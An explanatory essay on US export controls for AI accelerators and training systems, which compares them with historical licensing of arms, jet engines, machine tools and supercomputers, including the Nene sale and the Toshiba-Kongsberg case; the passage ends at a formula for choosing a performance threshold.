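# Controlling foreign sales of AI chips and large training systems

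## The chips, the sellers and the export law

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government's permission before supplying certain foreign buyers with the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has had such controls since October 2022, and they mainly affect China. The permission is an export licence, which authorises a particular export, re-export (onward shipment from one foreign country to another) or transfer within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department licenses most weapons under separate regulations.

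Private companies own the chip designs, the factories, the servers and most of the data centres, so the government controls foreign sales through them. It decides what they may sell and to whom, and it expects them to find out who is buying.

### What an accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, such as Nvidia's well-known H100. A neural network consists largely of numbers called parameters, and running the network means multiplying large tables of parameters by tables of numbers that represent the input. Each entry in the resulting table depends on only one row of one table and one column of the other, so a chip can compute thousands of entries at once. An accelerator devotes most of its silicon to thousands of simple multiply-and-add units, while an ordinary central processor has perhaps a few dozen cores, each good at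 long and varied sequences of instructions.

A single accelerator is still far too slow to train a large model. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Take round numbers for a large model, one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

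An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take roughly 9,500 years on one chip, or about four months on thirty thousand chips if the work divided perfectly.

Memory is the other reason for using many chips. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least 25 chips. Training needs several times more memory than that for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which exchange partial results many times in every step. They also give each group of chips a different portion of the text, and the groups have to combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can begin. If the network between the chips is slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait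 for data.

For this reason, a training system means the many accelerators working on one model, together with their servers and network, and export rules use totals as well as figures for single chips. BIS measures a chip's arithmetic speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a system or service.

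### Why supply can be controlled at all

Few companies can make these machines. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the open market and AMD is its main American rival, while Google and Amazon design chips that they use mainly in their own data centres. All four rely on outside factories, mainly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is the dominant contract manufacturer, or foundry, for advanced chips.

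An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data arrive fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added export controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, because a country that can make a good processor still needs this memory to make a good accelerator.

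Even fewer companies make the chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on cutting-edge chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A government with legal authority over this handful of firms can control most of the world's supply. This is difficult for Washington because U.S. companies are strongest in design, while much of the manufacturing, memory production and toolmaking takes place in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

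### One chip from design to data centre

Suppose engineers at Nvidia in California finish a design and send the files to the foundry TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers in Taiwan. A packager then cuts out the processors and joins them to the memory. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist assembly-and-test companies do the rest. Ownership at each stage depends on the contracts, but the designer usually buys the wafers from the foundry and keeps title while the packager works on them.

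Responsibility under export law starts before the first sale of a finished chip. A foundry can see the layout a customer has ordered, but it may know little about who will end up with the chip, and the customer could be a front for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore imposed checks on foundries and packagers. When one of them ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is of the controlled data-centre class unless the shipper can show otherwise. An April amendment (BIS, 2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether the designer or the packager has government approval or the designer meets set criteria for authorised designers. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers with links to certain countries.

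Nvidia now sells the packaged chip, and title passes to the buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several sales routes. Some end customers buy from Nvidia directly. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mount the chips in complete computers. Most of the rest buy from resellers, which are numerous, generally small and scattered across the world. Resellers get their stock from a few big distributors, such as Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, which seldom deal with end customers. On the longest route, the chip changes owner four times, passing from Nvidia to the server builder, then to the distributor, the reseller and finally the data-centre operator.

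According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are answerable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the legal meaning of knowledge covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and that a seller who deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as having known them. If a transaction has warning signs, the seller must inquire further, such as through a know-your-customer check of who the buyer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the goods.

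The reseller has legal duties of its own, even if it is a foreign company that has never dealt with an American one. US officials describe this principle as "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment by the Justice Department and then an arrest or extradition, which depends on another government. Access to the reseller's books may depend on that government too. The law is therefore clear enough about the responsibilities of the many small resellers, but it is hardest to enforce against them. They are also an obvious route for diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a place, user or use that was not authorised.

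The data centre is the last link in the chain. Its operator may use the chips itself or rent them out. A company whose main business is renting out accelerators is called a neocloud. Its customers have remote access, meaning they use the computing power over a network without ever holding a chip. No hardware crosses a border when a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Malaysia, so developers can get around controls that cover only shipments. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for large-scale rental of this sort. An operator that changes its customers after the chips have arrived may now need a licence too. Lawyers dispute how far the older rules already covered such arrangements, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)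 calls the bureau's assertions on this point contestable.

Location verification uses technical methods to establish where a chip is operating after delivery, whereas shipping papers record only where the server was supposed to go.

### The statute, the lists and the reach abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for these controls. According to CSIS, the government had previously relied on an emergency-powers law, and the 2018 act gave its powers a standing basis. BIS exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The chip controls have changed quickly because BIS can amend these regulations without a new act of Congress, and has often done so by interim final rule, which can take effect immediately, with public comment afterwards.

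The EAR can catch a sale because of the thing sold, the buyer or the use.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, with a separate paragraph for high-bandwidth memory, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, so an accelerator generally moves from 3A090 to 4A090 when a server builder installs it. Some servers are listed under other entries, for example because they also perform encryption. In those entries, the suffix ".z" marks the products that the chip controls also cover.

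The Entity List names companies, institutions and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them, in some cases even for ordinary goods. The chip rules add a broader test, which applies whether or not a company is listed. It covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). Sales to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore need a licence, just as sales to its parent would.

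Controls based on how an item will be used are older. According to CSET, the EAR have for more than 30 years barred unlicensed exports of any US-origin item, however harmless, when the exporter knows that it will help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. BIS may also tell a company, even orally, that a particular transaction needs a licence that the control list does not require.

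The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad, such as an accelerator made in Taiwan, put into a server there and shipped to Malaysia. The version for AI chips is paragraph (h) of *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and it sets conditions on the product and the destination. The product must be a chip or computer of the controlled kinds. It must also be either the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software, or the output of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. Practically every leading accelerator meets these conditions, because advanced foundries depend on American design software and tools. As for the destination, the November 2024 text covered chips bound for listed groups of countries, or for restricted-country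 companies anywhere. The scope has since become worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept it worldwide in November 2026 while repealing most of the January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips.

The direct product rule determines whether US law applies to a chip, not whether a shipment needs a licence. An H100 made in Taiwan and sold to a German carmaker is subject to the EAR, but the sale would ordinarily need no licence. Selling the same chip to a Chinese company's German subsidiary would require one. Before November 2026, the licence requirement covered about 40 countries, plus companies headquartered in China and the other restricted countries wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

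The policy BIS uses to review licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant the licence. It weighs each application without that presumption when the policy is case-by-case review.

American law on chip exports reaches further abroad than any other country's. CSIS found in 2025 that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the direct product rule, although the Netherlands and Japan both used their own laws in 2023 to require export licences for more chipmaking tools. The United States can claim jurisdiction over a chip in Taiwan or a lithography machine in the Netherlands, but its officials have conceded since 2022 that its controls lose their effect if other countries do not join.

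### The aim, the objection and the turns so far

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to stop certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology to threaten American security and foreign policy interests. It is concerned about advanced models that could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

The main objection to the controls is that a buyer who cannot get American chips will turn to another supplier, which will then use the added revenue to develop better chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls with the 1998 satellite restrictions, which he voted for and which led foreign makers to sell satellites without American parts. He also points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than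 300,000 a year earlier.

The rules have changed direction more than once:

- October 2022: BIS puts advanced AI chips for China under licence.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extends the controls to many more chips, after Nvidia had kept selling slightly slower ones to Chinese customers.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world, and the rule on foundries and packagers.
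- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS brings large-scale remote access by restricted-country companies under licence, adds five countries to the licence requirement and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.
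- December 2026: congressional leaders agree to attach three bills, on chip sales (AI Overwatch Act), chip tracking (Chip Security Act) and chipmaking tools (Match Act), to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*; as of 4 December none of the three is law.

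## How private arms sales came under government licence

Before 1914, private arms makers in Europe sold to almost any government that could pay, including governments likely to fight one another or the maker's own country. The largest were Krupp in Germany, Vickers in Britain and Schneider in France. They needed exports to keep their factories open, because an army that had just re-equipped might order no new guns for years.

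In April 1866, a few weeks before Prussia went to war with Austria, the Prussian war minister asked Alfred Krupp not to supply guns to Austria without the king's consent. Krupp would not promise, and the minister could do little more than ask. The British firm Vickers built the battleship *Mikasa*, flagship of the Japanese fleet that destroyed Russia's at Tsushima in 1905, and began building a large cruiser for Russia the same year. The French firm Schneider sold field guns to both Serbia and Bulgaria, which fought each other in 1913. In 1915 Bulgaria entered the First World War against France.

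Governments mostly encouraged the trade. Diplomats promoted their own country's firms, and French banks lent to Balkan states on the understanding that some of the money would buy French guns. The legal powers to stop sales were for emergencies. A British act of 1900 let the Crown ban arms exports to a named country by proclamation, and in August 1914 Britain seized a battleship that Vickers had built for the Ottoman Empire. Seizure was a harmful way to stop a sale at that stage, since the ship was finished and the customer was about to become an enemy. A licence requirement makes governments decide earlier, when refusal does less harm. In 1925 a conference at Geneva drew up a convention under which governments would license arms exports and publish the figures, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect.

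### The Nye Committee and the Neutrality Act

In the United States, the pressure for control came from the peace movement. In 1933, Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked three senators to start an inquiry into the arms industry, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. One of them, Gerald Nye of North Dakota, chaired the special committee that the Senate set up the following year. The U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death* traces the inquiry to widespread reports that arms manufacturers had improperly influenced the American decision to enter the First World War.

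The committee looked into the industry's profits, its foreign sales, the bidding for naval shipbuilding contracts and the events leading to the American declaration of war in 1917. From September 1934 to February 1936 it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. It found ample evidence that the industry had profited greatly from the war, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, but little support for the theory that arms makers had conspired to bring the country in, which was the charge that had drawn crowds to the hearings. It also found good evidence that American firms had won foreign orders with favours and commissions that amounted to bribing officials.

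The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost no American munitions company made only military goods, which matters more for chips than the committee's more dramatic findings. It names Westinghouse, General Electric, du Pont and General Motors among the largest suppliers to the Army and Navy, and all of them worked mainly for civilian customers. This made it hard to say where the arms industry began and ended. According to *Munition Makers*, an April 1936 news telegram in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, four committee members, including Nye, wanted to nationalise the industry, and three wanted stricter government supervision.

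Congress chose to supervise the arms industry and never nationalised it. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 required anyone in the business of making, exporting or importing arms to register with the Secretary of State, list the arms they made and pay a $500 fee. Each export also needed a licence. A National Munitions Control Board, chaired by the Secretary of State, oversaw the system and reported to Congress, and the president proclaimed the list of goods that counted as arms. The rules applied only to listed goods, so a company such as General Motors could be covered for its military products and still sell cars without a licence.

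The act gave the American government a regular peacetime record of who was exporting weapons, and to whom, but it gave officials very little choice about the sales themselves. The Secretary of State had to issue the licence unless the export would break the act, another law or a treaty. The act banned arms exports to countries at war only once the president had proclaimed that a war existed. In 1938 the State Department wanted to stop sales of aircraft to Japan, whose air force was bombing Chinese cities. The president had made no proclamation, so the department could not lawfully refuse the licences. Officials instead wrote to the manufacturers that they would issue licences for these sales only with great regret, and most firms stopped applying. In July 1940 Congress gave the president power to prohibit exports of military equipment when he judged it necessary for national defence.

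### The Nene sale

Britain did have the power to refuse in 1946, when the Soviet Union asked to buy its best jet engines, Rolls-Royce's powerful new Nene and the smaller Derwent. The fullest official account of what followed comes from Toby Low, then a junior Conservative minister, in Hansard (1953), the record of parliamentary debates.

In spring 1946 the Soviet government asked Britain for jet engines and the right to manufacture them. Clement Attlee's Labour government decided in July that the manufacturing rights were secret and refused to sell them. It also withheld the export licence for the engines themselves for some months on security grounds, but gave way after Soviet pressure. Rolls-Royce received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947, the Minister of Supply told the Commons (Hansard, 1948). The company seems to have expected approval, because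 its first contract dates from August 1946, a month before the permission, according to a trade minister's reply (Hansard, 1948). It also sold 30 Derwents, and the last of the 55 engines had left by January 1948.

Attlee himself approved the sale. Britain was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber, and Moscow had indicated that a refusal would damage relations, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was already working on much more powerful engines and, the ministry reported, was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. But the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting, and warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years.

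In public the government gave a more bureaucratic reason. The Nene was on the "open list", and a minister told Parliament that refusing a licence "would have been contrary to the general export policy prevailing at the time" (Hansard, 1948). This defence was weak because, as Low later explained, the open list determined only what a company could publish about an engine's characteristics and performance. Drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret, and any export still needed permission. The government had treated whether something was secret as if that decided whether a particular buyer should have it.

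Soviet engineers had Rolls-Royce's Derwent and Nene engines but no drawings, so they took the engines apart, measured the pieces and analysed the metals. They measured the Derwent and made metric drawings of it fairly quickly. The nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used for the hottest parts was harder to copy. It resists creep, the slow stretching of metal under load at high temperature. The first Soviet substitute withstood the heat but still crept, and when engineers tested the copied Derwent at the end of 1947, uneven combustion cracked its combustion chambers. The Nene copy also had metallurgical problems before the designer Vladimir Klimov reworked it into the VK-1, which had a larger turbine and passed about a tenth more air.

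The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947, and its prototypes used engines that Rolls-Royce had supplied. According to Low, by October 1949 Soviet squadrons had the aircraft and factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. That was three years after the first licence, the shortest time in Bevin's range. In combat in Korea, the MiG-15 outclassed every Western fighter except the American F-86. An air minister said in Hansard (1951) that British examiners had confirmed from captured parts that its engines were copies of the Nene, some of them developed to give more thrust. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a closed Senate hearing that the improved version was better than any American jet engine at the time.

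Accounts of the sale still conflict on whether Attlee also offered the Soviets licensed production. Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* reports that he did, in return for a promise of non-military use. Low told Parliament that the government had refused to allow it. His version seems safer, because he was attacking Labour's conduct at the time and had no motive to credit Labour with a refusal that never happened.

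### How much time the engines saved

The sale is usually said to have shortened Britain's lead in this type of engine by two years. Duncan Sandys, the Conservative Minister of Supply, gave that figure as his opinion in April 1953, and Low explained it two months later. Officials had estimated the lead at about five years in 1946, and by 1949 it had shrunk to three years or less. This calculation attributes the whole reduction to the sale, but the Soviets were also working from captured German engines and would presumably have made some progress without Rolls-Royce. Two years therefore looks more like an upper estimate, if the estimates of the lead are right. Neither minister explained how the leads were measured.

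Labour members argued that almost nothing had been lost. George Wigg, who forced the 1953 debate, said the engineers he had consulted all agreed that the real secret was the know-how, which the Soviets could not get by buying the engine. Another member claimed that the aircraft industry had told a parliamentary committee that no technical secrets were lost. Low replied, fairly convincingly, that the Soviets had an airframe waiting for a high-speed engine and chose to copy the Nene, so it was presumably better than anything else they had. The German designs they had been building until then were advanced but wore out quickly. The trouble with the alloys shows that a lack of know-how did slow the copying, though by months more than years.

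Later writers disagree about the sale's effect depending on the period they have in mind. *The Comet Affair* argues that the MiG-15 could not realistically have controlled the air over Korea without a British-built engine. The same article ends in May 1954, when a new class of Soviet bomber flew over Red Square with axial-flow engines, in which air passes straight through. These appeared to be more powerful than the best British equivalent, and the Soviets had apparently built them without British or American models to copy. Both judgements can be true. The sale probably brought one good fighter forward by up to two years, and there was a war during those years. Any effect on Soviet jet engines by the mid-1950s is much harder to find.

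Britain stopped exporting aero engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948, but a related argument began in the early 1950s over the Comet, the first jet airliner. Its later versions used the Avon, an advanced axial-flow engine, and airlines around the world wanted to buy them. This time a British Cabinet committee allowed the sales on certain conditions. No Comet could fly to or over Communist territory. For the first 18 months, British technicians would do all scheduled engine maintenance on British territory. Overseas staff who worked on the engines would need security screening, and spare engines abroad would be kept in buildings that the British owned and supervised. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and having an embassy official hold the key, but decided that this was excessive.

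Washington objected anyway, claiming a say over the sales because US assistance had gone into the Avon. This was an early version of the reasoning that now extends American law to chips made abroad. The Americans also had a commercial interest, and one of their negotiators admitted to the British ambassador that his side was "under pressure from their own aircraft industry", which had yet to fly a jet airliner. Nobody found out whether the safeguards would have worked, because the Comets were grounded in 1954 after a series of fatal accidents.

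### Arms sales under the 1976 act

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 is the basis of the present American system. Under the act, a foreign government can buy weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, the buyer signs an agreement with the US government, which usually buys the weapons from the manufacturer and passes them on. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer signs with the manufacturer, which must register with the State Department and obtain an export licence. Sales of AI chips are much closer to direct commercial sales, since the company finds the customer and sets the price, and the government decides only whether the sale may go ahead.

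The government must notify Congress of sales above certain values before it signs or issues the licence. Kerr's *Arms Sales* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the notice period as 15 days for commercial sales to NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, and 30 days for most other buyers. Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval during that period, and it can pass a law to block or change a sale at any point up to delivery.

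The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 resolutions of disapproval introduced since 1974, but Kerr found in August 2024 that Congress had never blocked a proposed sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. In the early years a concurrent resolution was enough, which takes a majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto, and in 1986 Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution. These resolutions fail mostly because a president who has proposed a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators can save a sale even if every other member of Congress opposes it.

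Presidents have used the veto at least twice to stop Congress from blocking arms sales. In 1986 both houses voted against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate again failed to override him.

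Congress can probably do more than its voting record shows. By custom, the State Department tells the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees about large sales before it gives formal notice, and an objection at that stage can delay a sale for months. An administration can shrink the deal, attach assurances or drop it without any vote. It is hard to know how often this changes a sale because the exchanges are mostly private. An administration can also choose not to follow the custom. The AI Overwatch Act, still a bill, would extend congressional review to chip sales.

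### Checking what happened to the weapons

Licensing decisions depend largely on what applicants say about their buyers. The State Department checks some of those statements through a programme called Blue Lantern, which covers direct commercial sales, according to the department's inspector general. The Defense Department monitors government-to-government sales separately. Blue Lantern officials, usually from the US embassy, try to confirm that a foreign buyer or middleman is genuine and that the goods are going, or have gone, to the destination named on the licence. They may do this before the department issues the licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery.

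The department began 305 checks in more than 60 countries in fiscal 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. It closed 226 cases that year and judged 67 of them, or 30%, unfavourable. The unfavourable share rose to more than a third in fiscal 2024, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and fell back below a third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

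Officials choose to check cases that already look risky, so the failure rate should be well above that of ordinary sales. An unfavourable result can also mean something milder than diversion, such as a foreign company that did not reply or details that did not match the application. The department handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, so the checks reach only about one in a hundred, and a sale that looks ordinary on paper is unlikely to get one. These figures therefore show that the checks find problems, but not how many problems there are or what share of American arms goes astray.

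Little may happen after a violation is found. The State Department must investigate when foreign partners break the conditions on how they use, transfer or secure American weapons, and must report violations to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that the department needed to improve both its investigations and its reporting.

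### How far chips resemble weapons

Arms licensing works as well as it does partly because weapons have few civilian buyers. If the State Department refuses a licence for a missile, the manufacturer loses a sale and an ally may be annoyed, but hospitals and banks are unaffected. The government can therefore require a licence for nearly every destination and accept some needless refusals. AI chips are sold to carmakers, universities, drug companies and cloud providers, and military laboratories often want the same models. Under a comparable rule for chips, officials would spend most of their effort on harmless sales, which helps explain why the chip rules concentrate on particular countries and on where a buyer is headquartered.

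The contrast is smaller between the companies than between the products. The largest arms suppliers that the Nye Committee investigated were mainly civilian businesses, and the Avon engine raised military concerns even when it powered passenger aircraft. But an Avon in an airliner had a visibly civilian use, and inspectors could see whether it was still on the wing. An accelerator's military value depends on what someone runs on it. The same machine can train a translation model one month and help design weapons the next, with no change visible to a visitor. A check like Blue Lantern's can establish that the chips are in the right building and belong to the right company, but it cannot by itself establish what they are computing, or for whom if the owner rents them out.

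The Nene sale also differs from a chip sale in what the buyer wanted. The Soviets wanted a design to copy, so 55 engines were plenty, and a limit of 20 would hardly have helped. Buyers of accelerators mostly want computing power. Fifty-five H100s would take about 170 years to train the trillion-parameter model described earlier, and taking one apart would not give the buyer a foundry able to make more. A limit on quantity could therefore be useful for chips, since most of the harm from selling them should grow with the number sold.

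## Licences for computers and machine tools since 1949

The closest precedents for chip licences are those for machine tools and computers, which most buyers wanted for civilian work. The makers were mostly private firms looking for customers. The United States could not control sales of these goods alone, because firms in Western Europe and Japan made many of the same things.

### The committee in Paris

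From January 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By the late 1980s its members were Japan and most of NATO. They kept three lists, covering atomic energy, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. Additions to the lists and exceptions for particular sales needed unanimous agreement, but each government could decide for itself whether to allow sales of goods in roughly the less sensitive half of the industrial list. The lists were secret, partly to shield governments from political opposition at home.

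CoCom had no founding treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a gentlemen's agreement, with no penalty for a government that ignored a decision. Each member's customs service and police were responsible for enforcement. The committee had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. A 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to countries that let strategic goods through, but that threat presumably weakened as Europe recovered and needed less aid.

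The members also depended on trade with the East to different degrees. In the early 1980s, it accounted for 1.7% of American exports but between 2% and 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States usually wanted longer lists than Europe and Japan did. It was also the only member that required foreigners to get its permission before re-exporting its goods, which some allies regarded as an infringement of their sovereignty. Allies also complained that American officials took so long to review their requests for exceptions that US firms might gain commercially.

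In 1976, the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then learned that France was already supplying similar machines and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because the French had never sought its approval for their sales and would not admit to them. Cyril Bath had followed the rules and lost the order, while the Soviet Union got its presses from France.

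### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, seems to have drawn a similar lesson after it refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines in the mid-1970s and a French rival apparently filled it. When the Soviets returned in 1979 and 1980, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

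The Soviet Union wanted the machines to make ship propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, and blades that are cut more accurately are quieter. A blade curves and twists along its length, so the cutter has to move and tilt in several directions, or axes, at once. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 could control nine axes, while CoCom barred selling the Soviet bloc machine tools that could control three or more.

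In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation ordered four MBP-110 machine tools for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the cutters and software for designing propellers. A small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office had arranged the deal for a finder's fee.

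Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both obtained export licences by misdescribing their goods. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to improve Leningrad's electricity supply. That model was not in the company's sales brochures, but nobody at the ministry queried it or noticed that a different machine was shipped. The first machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its controllers were for less capable machinery at a civilian site. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) records that the controllers were shipped as "spare parts", and that Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller machines, each with five axes, in 1983, disguised as drilling machines. The licensing offices had few staff to catch this. Even in 1987, Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom goods, and Norway had six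 officials overseeing its whole licensing system.

Accounts differ on how the violation was discovered. Japanese officials said that the trading firm's Moscow manager had demanded money for his silence and, when nobody paid, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified account by an unnamed CIA officer, dates the first American intelligence to 1986. Washington raised the matter with Tokyo twice that year. Japan denied the allegations both times, relying the second time on information from Toshiba, and admitted the violation only in mid-1987, after the American press had taken up the story.

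The damage was probably real, but officials' figures for it are unreliable. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to counteract this. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, which is too wide to be informative. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, but later decided it was the five-axis ones.

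The dates also cast doubt on the larger claims. Only two of the nine-axis machines were installed by December 1983, but the Victor III submarine, in service since the late 1970s, was already quieter than earlier Soviet classes. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports that Norwegian police found Kongsberg controls had also gone to the Soviet Union with 140 other computerised milling machines between 1974 and 1984. Its *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that the sellers were French, British, Italian and West German firms. Toshiba Machine's eight machines may have let shipyards make better propellers faster, but many sellers contributed to the progress that the estimate of seven to ten years attributes to one. The CIA officer adds that many in the Defense Department leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, so the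 department had a reason to favour high estimates.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty worth perhaps $100 million. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent company. Japan also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had handled the export, from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed extending the Norwegian time limit from two years to ten.

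Congress wanted to punish the companies too. The Reagan administration objected that this would discourage allies from cooperating, and in September 1987 President Reagan argued in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the real problem was national control systems. In August 1988 Congress nevertheless passed a trade act that barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies for the same period. Toshiba could still sell televisions and laptops to American consumers. American firms such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox had lobbied against a wider ban because many depended on Toshiba's parts.

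### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

Supercomputers were easier to control at first because there were few of them, nearly all came from American or Japanese manufacturers, and the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, asked in the 1980s for a large Cray machine to forecast the monsoon. The United States refused, but in 1987 it approved a smaller model, the Cray X-MP/14, for a weather centre in New Delhi. The conditions limited the machine to weather and related research, restricted who could use it and provided for monitoring. The refusal of the larger machine encouraged India to set up its own supercomputer programme, which in 1991 produced the PARAM 8000 by linking many commercially available processors. American officials still considered Indian supercomputers limited in 1998.

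Machines like PARAM raised the question of how much performance a government could still control. For most of the 1990s US rules measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating of what a computer could do on paper. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a test for choosing the threshold. Controls make sense only if important military problems need powerful computers, some hostile country is able to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. A threshold should therefore fall in this range:

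highest performance that cannot be controlled < threshold < performance that military uses need

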